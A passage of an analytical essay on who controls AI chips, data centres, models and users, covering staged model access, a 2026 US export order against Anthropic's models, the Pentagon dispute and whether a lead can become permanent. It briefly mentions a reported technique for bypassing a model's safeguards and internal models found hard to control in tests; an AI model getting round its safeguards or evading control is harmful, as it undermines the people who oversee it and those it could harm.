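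A developer may also lose control of the chips that run its model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that the developer may not be able to use these chips for its research, unlike chips it rents for itself, even though it earns money from the model.

The revenue split between AI developers and cloud companies varies a good deal. Suppose a customer spends a dollar on Claude through a cloud company and the computing costs 40 cents. Anthropic pays for the computing and reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the remaining 60 cents, keeping about 30 cents itself. OpenAI used to receive 20 cents of each dollar from the products Microsoft hosted, and paid none of the computing costs. Since April 2026 it has received nothing from those products, which gives it a good reason to attract customers to its own service or to Amazon's.

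Many businesses already have accounts, security reviews and spending commitments with cloud companies, which gives those companies a customer base that model developers find hard to match. Amazon charges the same prices as OpenAI for OpenAI's models, but lets customers count the purchase towards money they have already promised to spend on its cloud. A business with an unspent commitment would therefore pay less in effect by buying from Amazon. The same service also sells models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon itself, which gives Amazon some power to steer customers between competing developers, including towards its own products.

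### Two groups of users, and countries with none

Developers also give different users different levels of access. In spring 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos class of models too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a few organisations use them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable's safeguards block help with hacking and sensitive biology, while approved Mythos users get the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement in September, when it offered Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

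Staged access lets a developer earn money from a dangerous model without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. It also lets the developer choose which organisations get those abilities first. A bank or power company with early access can find and repair flaws in its software before competitors without access can fix theirs, and before attackers have a comparable model.

Other restrictions depend on the user's country. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere whose majority owners are in China. Anthropic blames Chinese developers for fraudulent accounts, which suggests that such bans can be evaded. A government can also block a foreign service. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and Apple and Google's Italian app stores stopped offering its app. Italians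 could still download DeepSeek's R1 weights and run the model on their own machines.

Open-weight licences can contain restrictions too. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and its usage policy withholds rights to the model from people and companies based in the European Union. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows almost any use, including training other models on R1's outputs. A developer can sue a large company that breaks its licence, but it has little hope of finding every small user who does.

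A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. If 100,000 people have copies and 99 per cent delete them on request, 1,000 copies remain, and each holder can make more. The developer can stop hosting the download and choose stricter terms for its next model. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which anyone has full control over who uses the weights. Even that decision wasn't entirely OpenAI's, because the October 2025 contract let it release open weights only for models that met agreed capability criteria.

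### Eighteen days without Fable

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the government could apply the order to foreign nationals in California.

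Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

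The government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. By this account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

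If that account is right, the order was disproportionate. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it conceded that someone would probably find a broader way around the safeguards eventually. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. Such testing evidently does not guarantee that a developer may keep selling its model.

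The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, but the company was still working to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Without any new law, the government had gained a say in who could use a private company's model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 was available only to selected American organisations that the government had approved, and that Anthropic would coordinate with officials before restoring access for other partners.

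Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### The Pentagon and permitted uses

A government can also use its position as a customer to influence what a model may be used for. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

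In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let it remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" and concluded that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

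A federal court ruled that the US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority reasoned that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work that the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further appeal.

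The Pentagon reasonably worries that a supplier could change a tool the military relies on in a crisis. Its supporters can add that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Anthropic can reply that sellers routinely set conditions, and that a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Besides ending a purchase, the designation restricted what other companies could use when working for the Pentagon.

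The court was concerned about Anthropic's right to modify the model, whereas the original dispute was over its right to restrict uses. An agreement to give the Pentagon a fixed copy of the weights would address the court's concern, because Anthropic couldn't then alter the model without the department's help. But it would worsen the dispute over uses, because Anthropic would have almost no way to see or stop a use it had forbidden.

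### Which releases need a licence

No US federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Developers submit to government testing largely by agreement, and the June order shows how officials can intervene afterwards. California requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require prior approval for general-purpose models either. A developer must notify the European Commission once a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, and must assess and reduce any serious risks the model could pose across the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. Recalling an open-weight model would do little more than remove the official download.

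China comes closest to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice they need the internet regulator's clearance before launching a chatbot. The rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

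### Models that stay inside the company

That exemption covers what may be the most important use of a frontier model. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

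A ban on selling such a model would protect the public from customers who might misuse it, but its developer could still use it for research. In the production function introduced at the start, M₂ = g(C, X, A), the banned model M₁ would no longer bring in revenue for compute (C) or users' records for the data (X). The developer could still use it to generate other training data and help find better algorithms (A).

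A ban meant to slow the leading developer could help protect its lead. The developer might even have more compute for research. If it had planned to use a third of its chips to serve the new model and instead gave them all to researchers, its research compute would rise by half. It couldn't give up all its sales for long, since Anthropic's compute payments for the coming year roughly equal its annualized third-quarter revenue. But it could keep selling its older models, and if the ban applied to everyone, no competitor could win over its customers with a better one. Rivals couldn't distil the new model either.

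Existing rules cover only some internal use of models. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European AI Act mostly excludes models that a company uses only for its own processes. The American export order of June applied inside Anthropic, but only to foreign employees. As Anthropic described it, the order did not stop American staff from using the models for research.

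To close this gap, a law would have to regulate training or internal use directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would do so. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed it. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would cover systems already in use (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

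The narrower ban would be hard to define because Claude already writes most of the code for its successors while people direct the work. Legislators would have to decide how much human direction is enough. Inspectors would have to check what models were doing inside the company, and even METR, which Anthropic invited in, could publish only part of what it found.

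## Companies and states that hold several inputs at once

A developer that keeps its best model for its own research still needs chips, buildings and electricity to train the next one, and no AI company makes all of these itself. The table gives each actor's main source for each of six inputs. An actor rents an input if it pays another party for it, including when it buys chips that another company designed. It influences an input if it has a stake in someone else's supply, guarantees that supply, or has legal power over it. It lacks an input if it has too little to matter. For a state, "owned" means only that the state or companies based there have the input.

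| Actor | AI chip designs | Chip factories | Data centres | Electricity | Leading models | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned | Rented | Owned | Rented | Owned | Owned |
| Microsoft | Rented | Rented | Owned | Rented | Rented | Owned |
| Amazon | Owned | Rented | Owned | Rented | Influenced | Owned |
| Meta | Rented | Rented | Owned | Rented | Owned | Owned |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Rented | Rented | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned |
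| Nvidia | Owned | Rented | Influenced | Influenced | Influenced | Lacking |
| OpenAI | Rented | Rented | Rented | Rented | Owned | Owned |
| Anthropic | Rented | Rented | Rented | Rented | Owned | Owned |
| United States | Owned | Influenced | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| China | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned |
| Taiwan | Lacking | Owned | Lacking | Rented | Lacking | Lacking |
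| Netherlands | Lacking | Influenced | Lacking | Owned | Lacking | Lacking |
| Gulf states | Lacking | Lacking | Owned | Owned | Influenced | Lacking |

These marks are judgements, and they ignore quality and quantity. Only China is marked "owned" for every input, although its chip factories are years behind TSMC's. The Netherlands influences chip factories because none of them can print the finest circuits without ASML's machines. Taiwan runs its own power stations but imports nearly all their fuel.

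### Google's integration stops at the factory

Google is the clearest case of vertical integration, where one company owns several successive steps of production. It designs its TPU chips, installs them in its own data centres, trains its Gemini models on them, and offers the models to people who already use its search engine and phones. Microsoft and Meta design chips too, but Epoch AI notes that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

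Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that the technology itself pushes firms to hold several inputs at once. Chips, cloud computing, models and applications are worth more together, so a firm that has one gains by adding the others. Early investments also bring experience and data that make later ones more productive. On this view, concentration is a lasting result of building ever larger models, and competition alone won't correct it.

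Google fits this account well, but no company in the table has extended its integration to advanced chipmaking. A leading-edge factory has to run nearly full to pay for itself. Even the four largest American AI chip designers together used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so Google alone would struggle to fill a factory. Its competitors would hesitate to send their designs to a factory that Google owned. TSMC gets orders from rival companies partly because it doesn't compete with them. Google therefore depends on TSMC and the memory makers.

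Google also supplies its rivals. It rents chips to Anthropic and, according to Cen and colleagues, has a $10 billion cloud contract with Meta. It could refuse to renew such contracts, but it would lose the income, and the rivals would move to other clouds.

### SpaceX's mergers

SpaceX acquired its AI inputs through mergers. In March 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network, X, in a deal that valued X at $33 billion. SpaceX then bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now has the Colossus data centres, gas turbines to power them, the Grok models, and X, which provides a constant supply of posts to train on and a place to offer Grok.

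The mergers removed the need for contracts between the companies and let the rocket business help pay for data centres, but they didn't add any chips. Having every input after the chip factory doesn't guarantee a leading model. SpaceX rents a great deal of computing capacity to Anthropic, which suggests that it expects to earn more from renting those chips to a competitor than from using them for Grok.

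### Tenants with the best models

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders in models but rent most of their compute. Renting let them expand without first raising the full price of the buildings and chips, and use several suppliers at once. Microsoft, by contrast, has its own data centres and business customers but licenses OpenAI's models. Microsoft and OpenAI each have something the other needs, which helps explain why their partnership has survived repeated renegotiation.

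Cloud companies have bought stakes in their tenants too. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google is also an investor. One might expect a shareholder to be a gentler landlord. Suppose a cloud company owns a fraction s of a developer and raises its rent by a dollar. The cloud company gains the dollar but loses s dollars through its share of the developer's lower profit, so its net gain is

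1 − s

A supplier that owns 15 per cent of a customer still keeps 85 cents of each extra dollar it charges that customer. A minority stake therefore does little to discourage high prices, and only full ownership removes the incentive to charge them. Google's stake in Anthropic is more useful as a hedge. If Anthropic's models take customers from Google's, Google still owns part of Anthropic and collects rent from it for computing capacity.

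These ties have produced loose groups. Cen and colleagues used software to identify organisations that share many connections, and the software grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce and the data-analysis company Palantir. But about 55 per cent of the links run between groups, so belonging to one evidently doesn't stop a company from dealing with companies in another.

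In September 2025 ASML agreed to invest €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral for a stake of about 11 per cent and an advisory seat on its strategic committee. The two companies planned to explore uses of AI in ASML's products, research and operations. The stake links Europe's strongest chokepoint in the AI supply chain to one of its best-known model developers, much further along the chain. It doesn't give Mistral any chips, which the company still has to buy or rent.

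### Nvidia pays some of its own customers

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also had $118 billion of credit guarantees (including $105 billion for one data-centre project in Ohio) and $32 billion of commitments to smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia might also help suppliers that need capital to expand.

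Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended such investments in 2025 by saying it was important for Nvidia's chips to run all the top models. This is a reasonable commercial aim for a company whose biggest customers are designing their own chips. But the investments also mean that Nvidia supplies some of the money used to buy its products.

Nvidia owns 10 per cent of the cloud company CoreWeave, according to *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). When Nvidia buys newly issued CoreWeave shares, CoreWeave can spend the cash on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia records any such sale as revenue. CoreWeave rents the chips to developers such as OpenAI. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI too, so some of the rent may also come from Nvidia.

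A little arithmetic shows why a chip designer might find this attractive. Suppose that Nvidia funds a fraction f of a customer's order by buying its shares, and that m is Nvidia's gross margin. On each dollar of chips, Nvidia receives a dollar, spends 1 − m on making them and has already paid out f. Its cash gain is

1 − (1 − m) − f = m − f

In late 2025 Nvidia expected a gross margin of about 75 per cent. At that margin, it could fund half of a customer's order by buying the customer's shares and, even if the shares became worthless, still have 25 cents left from each dollar of the order after production costs.

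That calculation is right only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. During a shortage, another buyer would have paid the full price without Nvidia's help, so Nvidia would lose all of f if the shares became worthless. Funding customers therefore costs Nvidia least when demand is weak, which is also when investors most need to know about the funding.

Supplier finance is common in many industries. Carmakers, for example, lend money to drivers, who repay it from wages earned elsewhere. The AI version works the same way if businesses and consumers pay OpenAI for its models, OpenAI pays CoreWeave, and the rent covers the cost of the chips. In that case, Nvidia's investment has only brought a sale forward. But if those outside payments fall short and Nvidia invests more to fill the gap, its reported sales will look healthy despite weak demand until it stops investing. Makers of telecoms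 equipment, including Lucent, lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost a lot of money when many of those customers failed.

For now the evidence favours the ordinary explanation. Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter alone was $115.8 billion, about twice what it spent on shares in nine months. Even if all of that investment came back as chip orders, it would account for only a small part of sales. Chip rents also rose in early 2026, which would be unlikely if there were a glut of machines.

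The guarantees are harder to assess because they cost nothing unless a borrower defaults. Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as collateral for loans, according to Yicai, a Chinese business outlet summarising the US Federal Reserve's November financial stability report. If the borrower defaults and the chips sell for less than the guaranteed amount, the designer pays the difference. The equity analyst James Kisner described Nvidia as "double exposed" because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. A slump would probably also lower the price of used chips, so the guarantees would fall due at the same time.

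Lenders and regulators can't easily add up these promises. In *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $3 trillion of obligations outside the recorded debt of seven large technology companies. More than $1 trillion was for leases that hadn't started, and the rest for guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service. The total is a theoretical maximum, far above any likely loss. Still, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

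Announced deals can exaggerate how much money is circulating between companies. In 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, and a letter of intent mentioned an investment of up to $100 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the figure was "never a commitment", and by February 2026 the expected investment was closer to $20 billion.

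Deals that form a loop between companies may also return very little money to where it started. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, which bought shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Even if all of Microsoft's investment had reached OpenAI, and these deals give no evidence that it did, it would cover only 0.6 per cent of that promised spending.

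### Headquarters, factories and government control

A country can be linked to AI production through companies headquartered there or through production on its territory. Liu and Turobov, researchers at the University of Cambridge, count these links separately across their 137 elements of AI production. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine elements, but the country hosts production or operations for only one. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link alone establishes that a government has control.

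A government has different powers over companies based in its country than over foreign-owned factories there. It can order a domestic company to stop selling to someone, as Washington did when it restricted Anthropic's models. It can inspect a foreign-owned factory, tax it or cut off its power. It could even seize the building, but it might then have no engineers, spare parts or software updates to run it.

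Micron is an American company, but it has so far made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC is Taiwanese but has factories in Arizona. In a crisis, the US government could give Micron orders that its overseas plants might be unable to carry out. It could protect TSMC's Arizona factories but could not supply the company's know-how.

Governments can also exercise control over a company that has neither its headquarters nor its main factory in their country. TSMC has both in Taiwan, yet American rules bar it from making AI chips for Chinese customers. A count of national positions would leave out this power. It would also give ASML's monopoly no more weight than any other single element. The Netherlands, which has ASML's headquarters and main factory, probably gains more leverage from ASML than Switzerland does from all nine of its elements.

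The United States and China have positions in most or all of the 14 layers into which Liu and Turobov sort the elements. The Gulf states have positions in far fewer, and their data centres depend on American export licences. The word "owned" in a state's row can overstate what its government can do. The US government has jurisdiction over Anthropic but couldn't persuade the company to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and the dispute ended up in court.

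### If everyone else refused to deal

If every other actor refused to deal with them, OpenAI and Anthropic could not produce a better model next year. The first input they would lack is data centres, so from the first day they would have almost nowhere to run a model. They would still have their weights, methods and researchers, and Anthropic would have a great deal of cash.

Google would do much better. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, more than most of 2026's Claude models took to train, in

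10²⁶ / (5 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 50,000 seconds

or about 14 hours. Google also has the models, data and staff to use them. It would need electricity, though, and it buys most of its supply. If utilities joined the boycott, Google would have to stop as soon as its backup generators ran out of fuel. If they kept supplying it, the first missing input would be new chips.

Google could then build a better model but would probably lose ground. Suppose that a tenth of its chips failed during the year, that better methods tripled what each remaining chip could achieve, and that Google doubled its training compute by taking back chips from cloud customers. Its effective training compute would grow by

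0.9 × 3 × 2 = 5.4

times. Competitors with the same improvement in methods and the usual fourfold growth in training compute would grow 12-fold. Google could take back the customers' chips only once, so it would fall behind faster in the second year.

SpaceX could also train a better model during a boycott. It would get back the chips it rents to Anthropic, though it would lose about a third of its revenue. It generates much of its own electricity but needs other companies' gas. As long as it could get gas, it too would run short of new chips first.

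The United States could rely on its large stock of existing chips for a year. It would probably run short of high-bandwidth memory first, because South Korean companies make most of it and Micron's main plants for it are abroad. American companies could make some advanced logic chips at home but would lack the memory to go with them.

China would run short of the same input, and sooner, because CXMT can't yet make enough of it. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so they would still be able to train better models next year. They would also lose access to rented foreign chips and to American models they could distil. The United States and its allies have imposed a partial version of this boycott since 2022, and Chinese models have kept improving.

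## Does control of these inputs make a lead permanent?

No company or country could keep producing better models for long if everyone else refused to deal with it. Some writers nevertheless think that one of them could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The argument has four premises:

1. Better models make their owner's research faster.
2. The owner keeps the gains.
3. The owner can turn those gains into more chips, power, data and users.
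4. Nobody outside can withhold an input that the owner needs.

If all four are true, the lead grows until others cannot catch up.

Few people defend the argument in exactly this form. The closest defence is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson that is mainly about countries and describes itself as speculative. Moggi makes a weaker claim, that the technology keeps giving large firms cumulative advantages. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expects the industry to become less competitive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. The careers charity 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power as the world's second most important problem. It told Forethought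 that their research was one of the main influences on the ranking.

### How a lead grows

Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative size for ever. Forethought's essay asks what would happen if AI made growth speed up as an economy got larger, and uses this formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. If one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, the larger is three times the size of the smaller when kt reaches 0.25, six times at 0.4 and 51 times at 0.49. At 0.5 the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so it can describe only a limited period. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. The same mathematics would apply to two AI developers if each one's research sped up in proportion to the quality of its models.

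In this model the smaller economy reaches every size that the larger one reached, always after the same delay, even though the gap in size between them keeps growing. So even runaway growth makes a lead permanent only if the leader uses the delay to do something that the follower can't undo, such as buying most of the world's chips. The essay's most extreme example is a country that claims most of the solar system's resources while it is ahead. Those resources far exceed the Earth's, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

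### Research gets harder

Diminishing returns could shrink a lead instead. If Burtsev's ratio R is below 1, a small advantage in capability fades from one development cycle to the next. The leader also meets the hard problems first, while its followers work on problems they know someone has solved.

Better models do make research faster, but perhaps not by enough for an advantage to grow. Estimates disagree on whether progress already sustains its own acceleration. Defenders of the stronger claim can point to the doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR measured, and to the chance that a new architecture will open up easier problems.

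### Keeping the gains

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. Competitors learn from announcements, hire researchers, distil models and take products apart, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Such an effort would conflict with the leader's own commercial interests. AI can supply a great deal of thinking, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, whose workers would use them to build robots. Those robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany.

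A developer could instead keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for chips. Secrecy would therefore support the second premise but weaken the third.

Secrecy also cuts a developer off from other people's improvements. Burtsev models a group of closed laboratories and an open network whose members put in 20 per cent less effort but share more. A closed laboratory first reaches the illustrative threshold for superintelligence after 16.5 years, and a member of the open network first reaches it after 12.6. Burtsev chose these parameters to show the mechanism, so the size of the difference means little.

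Imitation may still leave followers further behind in capability than they are now. A four-month lag is now worth about a threefold difference in effective compute. If AI squared the yearly efficiency gain, from sixfold to 36-fold, while training compute kept growing fourfold, the same lag would be worth

(4 × 36)^(1/3) ≈ 5.2

times. The followers would be no later than before, but customers might care much more about the difference.

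### Turning better models into more inputs

Chips, power plants and factories take years to build. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, so a developer that reaches AGI with twice the compute AGI needs must still expand its capacity 50-fold. That would take 15.6 years at the roughly 28 per cent annual growth in Burtsev's example, or 3.6 years at the threefold growth of 2025. Growth over 3.6 years is fast enough for the scenarios in which software takes a decade to get from AGI to superintelligence, but much too slow for the one in which it takes less than six months. Construction therefore restrains a lead most when software improves fastest, which is the case that worries people most.

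Davidson considers whether a single company could overcome this limit. Suppose it has a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, so overtaking the rest of the world would take nearly nine years. The company would probably lose its monopoly long before then. Davidson has since come to think that faster doubling is more plausible, because the software would improve a great deal before the building began. The summary of a January 2026 interview on MyPodcastData lists among its topics why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

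A developer also has to earn profits before it can reinvest them. Smith (2025) warns in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* that AI could work and spread quickly without earning its makers much, and has suggested elsewhere that the industry may be more competitive than people expect. If a competitor offers nearly the same model three months later, the leader can charge a high price for only three months.

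In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar gives reasons to expect larger profits, at least for the cloud companies. American railways charged by weight and distance, and couldn't easily see which farms were doing well or go into farming themselves. Regulators also eventually limited their rates. Cloud companies charge for every use of a model, can see which applications are succeeding, and already sell competing software. Brookings (2026) similarly accuses the largest technology companies of using exclusionary practices to extend their power into AI. But if cloud companies take most of the profit, less of it goes to the developers with the best models.

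### The limit on a growing share of compute

A developer that gets its chips by outbidding other users will eventually run out of users to outbid. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose that they start with 20 per cent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. After t years their share is

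s(t) = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, though the growth rates are close to those of 2025. Outside forecasts of the two companies' power capacity suggest another year of roughly fourfold growth in 2026. But by October, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's very fast growth had slowed in the third quarter, but thought it would probably pick up again.

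The formula puts the two companies' share of the world's compute at 100 per cent after about 5.6 years, but these growth rates become hard to sustain before then. When the companies have about 79 per cent, their extra demand takes up the whole increase in the world's compute. To keep growing fourfold beyond that point, they would need more chips than the industry adds and would have to take the rest from everyone else. Either their growth then slows to the industry's rate or the industry has to grow faster.

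Faster growth in the whole industry's compute would be very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling compute every year would require spending to grow about 3.1-fold annually (4/1.3). Epoch AI says only that spending would have to more than double each year. Even doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

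A slowdown wouldn't stop progress, because developers could still find better methods and the stock of chips would keep growing for years. But it would weaken the case for a permanent lead, since a leader could no longer expand its compute much faster than everyone else. The 80 per cent would also be split between two competitors, so if they had equal shares, each would have only 40 per cent of the world's compute.

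### Suppliers and states that can refuse

No company today meets the premise that nobody can withhold an input it needs. In the previous section's self-sufficiency test, even Google would run short of new chips, and Anthropic would have almost nowhere to run its models. A single US government order made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days.

Davidson replies that a large enough leader could survive a refusal. If the United States had more than half of world output and all trade stopped, every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level, but the United States would still have more than half and would still be growing faster. It could therefore insist on terms that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually. The United States now has only about a quarter of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates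 that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output and most of the chip supply chain, so the premise is much more plausible for a coalition than for a company or a single country. But a cautious government might refuse to take part, because once the coalition had outgrown everyone else, some of its members could outgrow the rest.

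Other countries and suppliers can also refuse to cooperate before the leader stops needing them. The more convincing the argument for a permanent lead becomes, the stronger their reason to refuse while refusal still works.

### A better model or more chips

Suppose a developer's models are a year ahead of everyone else's, but it rents all its compute. If the lead comes entirely from better methods, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, each of its chips does as much as six of a competitor's. Chips are then worth more to this developer than to the companies that own them. If a chip earns $6 an hour running the leading model and $2 running the owner's weaker one, any rent between $2 and $6 leaves both sides better off. If several owners have chips to spare, the developer can make them compete and pay close to $2. If one owner leaves, the developer loses some capacity but probably keeps its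 lead.

Now suppose that a single rival, whose own models are a year behind, owns every chip that the developer could rent. The rival can charge nearly $6. It can also refuse to renew the contract, which leaves the developer with excellent weights and nothing to run them on. At its old pace, the rival would match those models about a year later. For a million chips, giving up as much as $4 an hour each would cost it

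4 × 8,760 × 1,000,000 ≈ $35 billion

over that year. That is a high price, but a company might pay it to remove its strongest competitor, especially if it thought the competitor's lead would otherwise become permanent.

The owner of the chips can dictate terms to the developer when no other owner has spare chips. When several owners want the developer's business, the developer can dictate terms to them. It could improve its position in that case by offering its model weights to another country's government or to a company building data centres, but the new capacity might come too late.

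Anthropic falls between these two cases. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks the company has more room for error than smaller developers because it rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. The analyst also distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits. During a shortage, Anthropic's other providers might have no capacity ready.

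SpaceX has a weaker model than Anthropic but has so far chosen to rent compute to it. SpaceX described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" and expected to sign similar contracts, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. But it kept training its own next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus 2, according to the filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic planned to use the rented chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers, so if SpaceX ended the deal, Anthropic's customers would be affected before its research, unless it moved chips from research to serving customers.

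Amazon has more to lose from a refusal. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. The stake is worth more than seven years of those payments at $10 billion a year. This gives Amazon a good reason not to ruin Anthropic, although a minority stake does little to discourage a supplier from raising its prices.

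### A financial collapse

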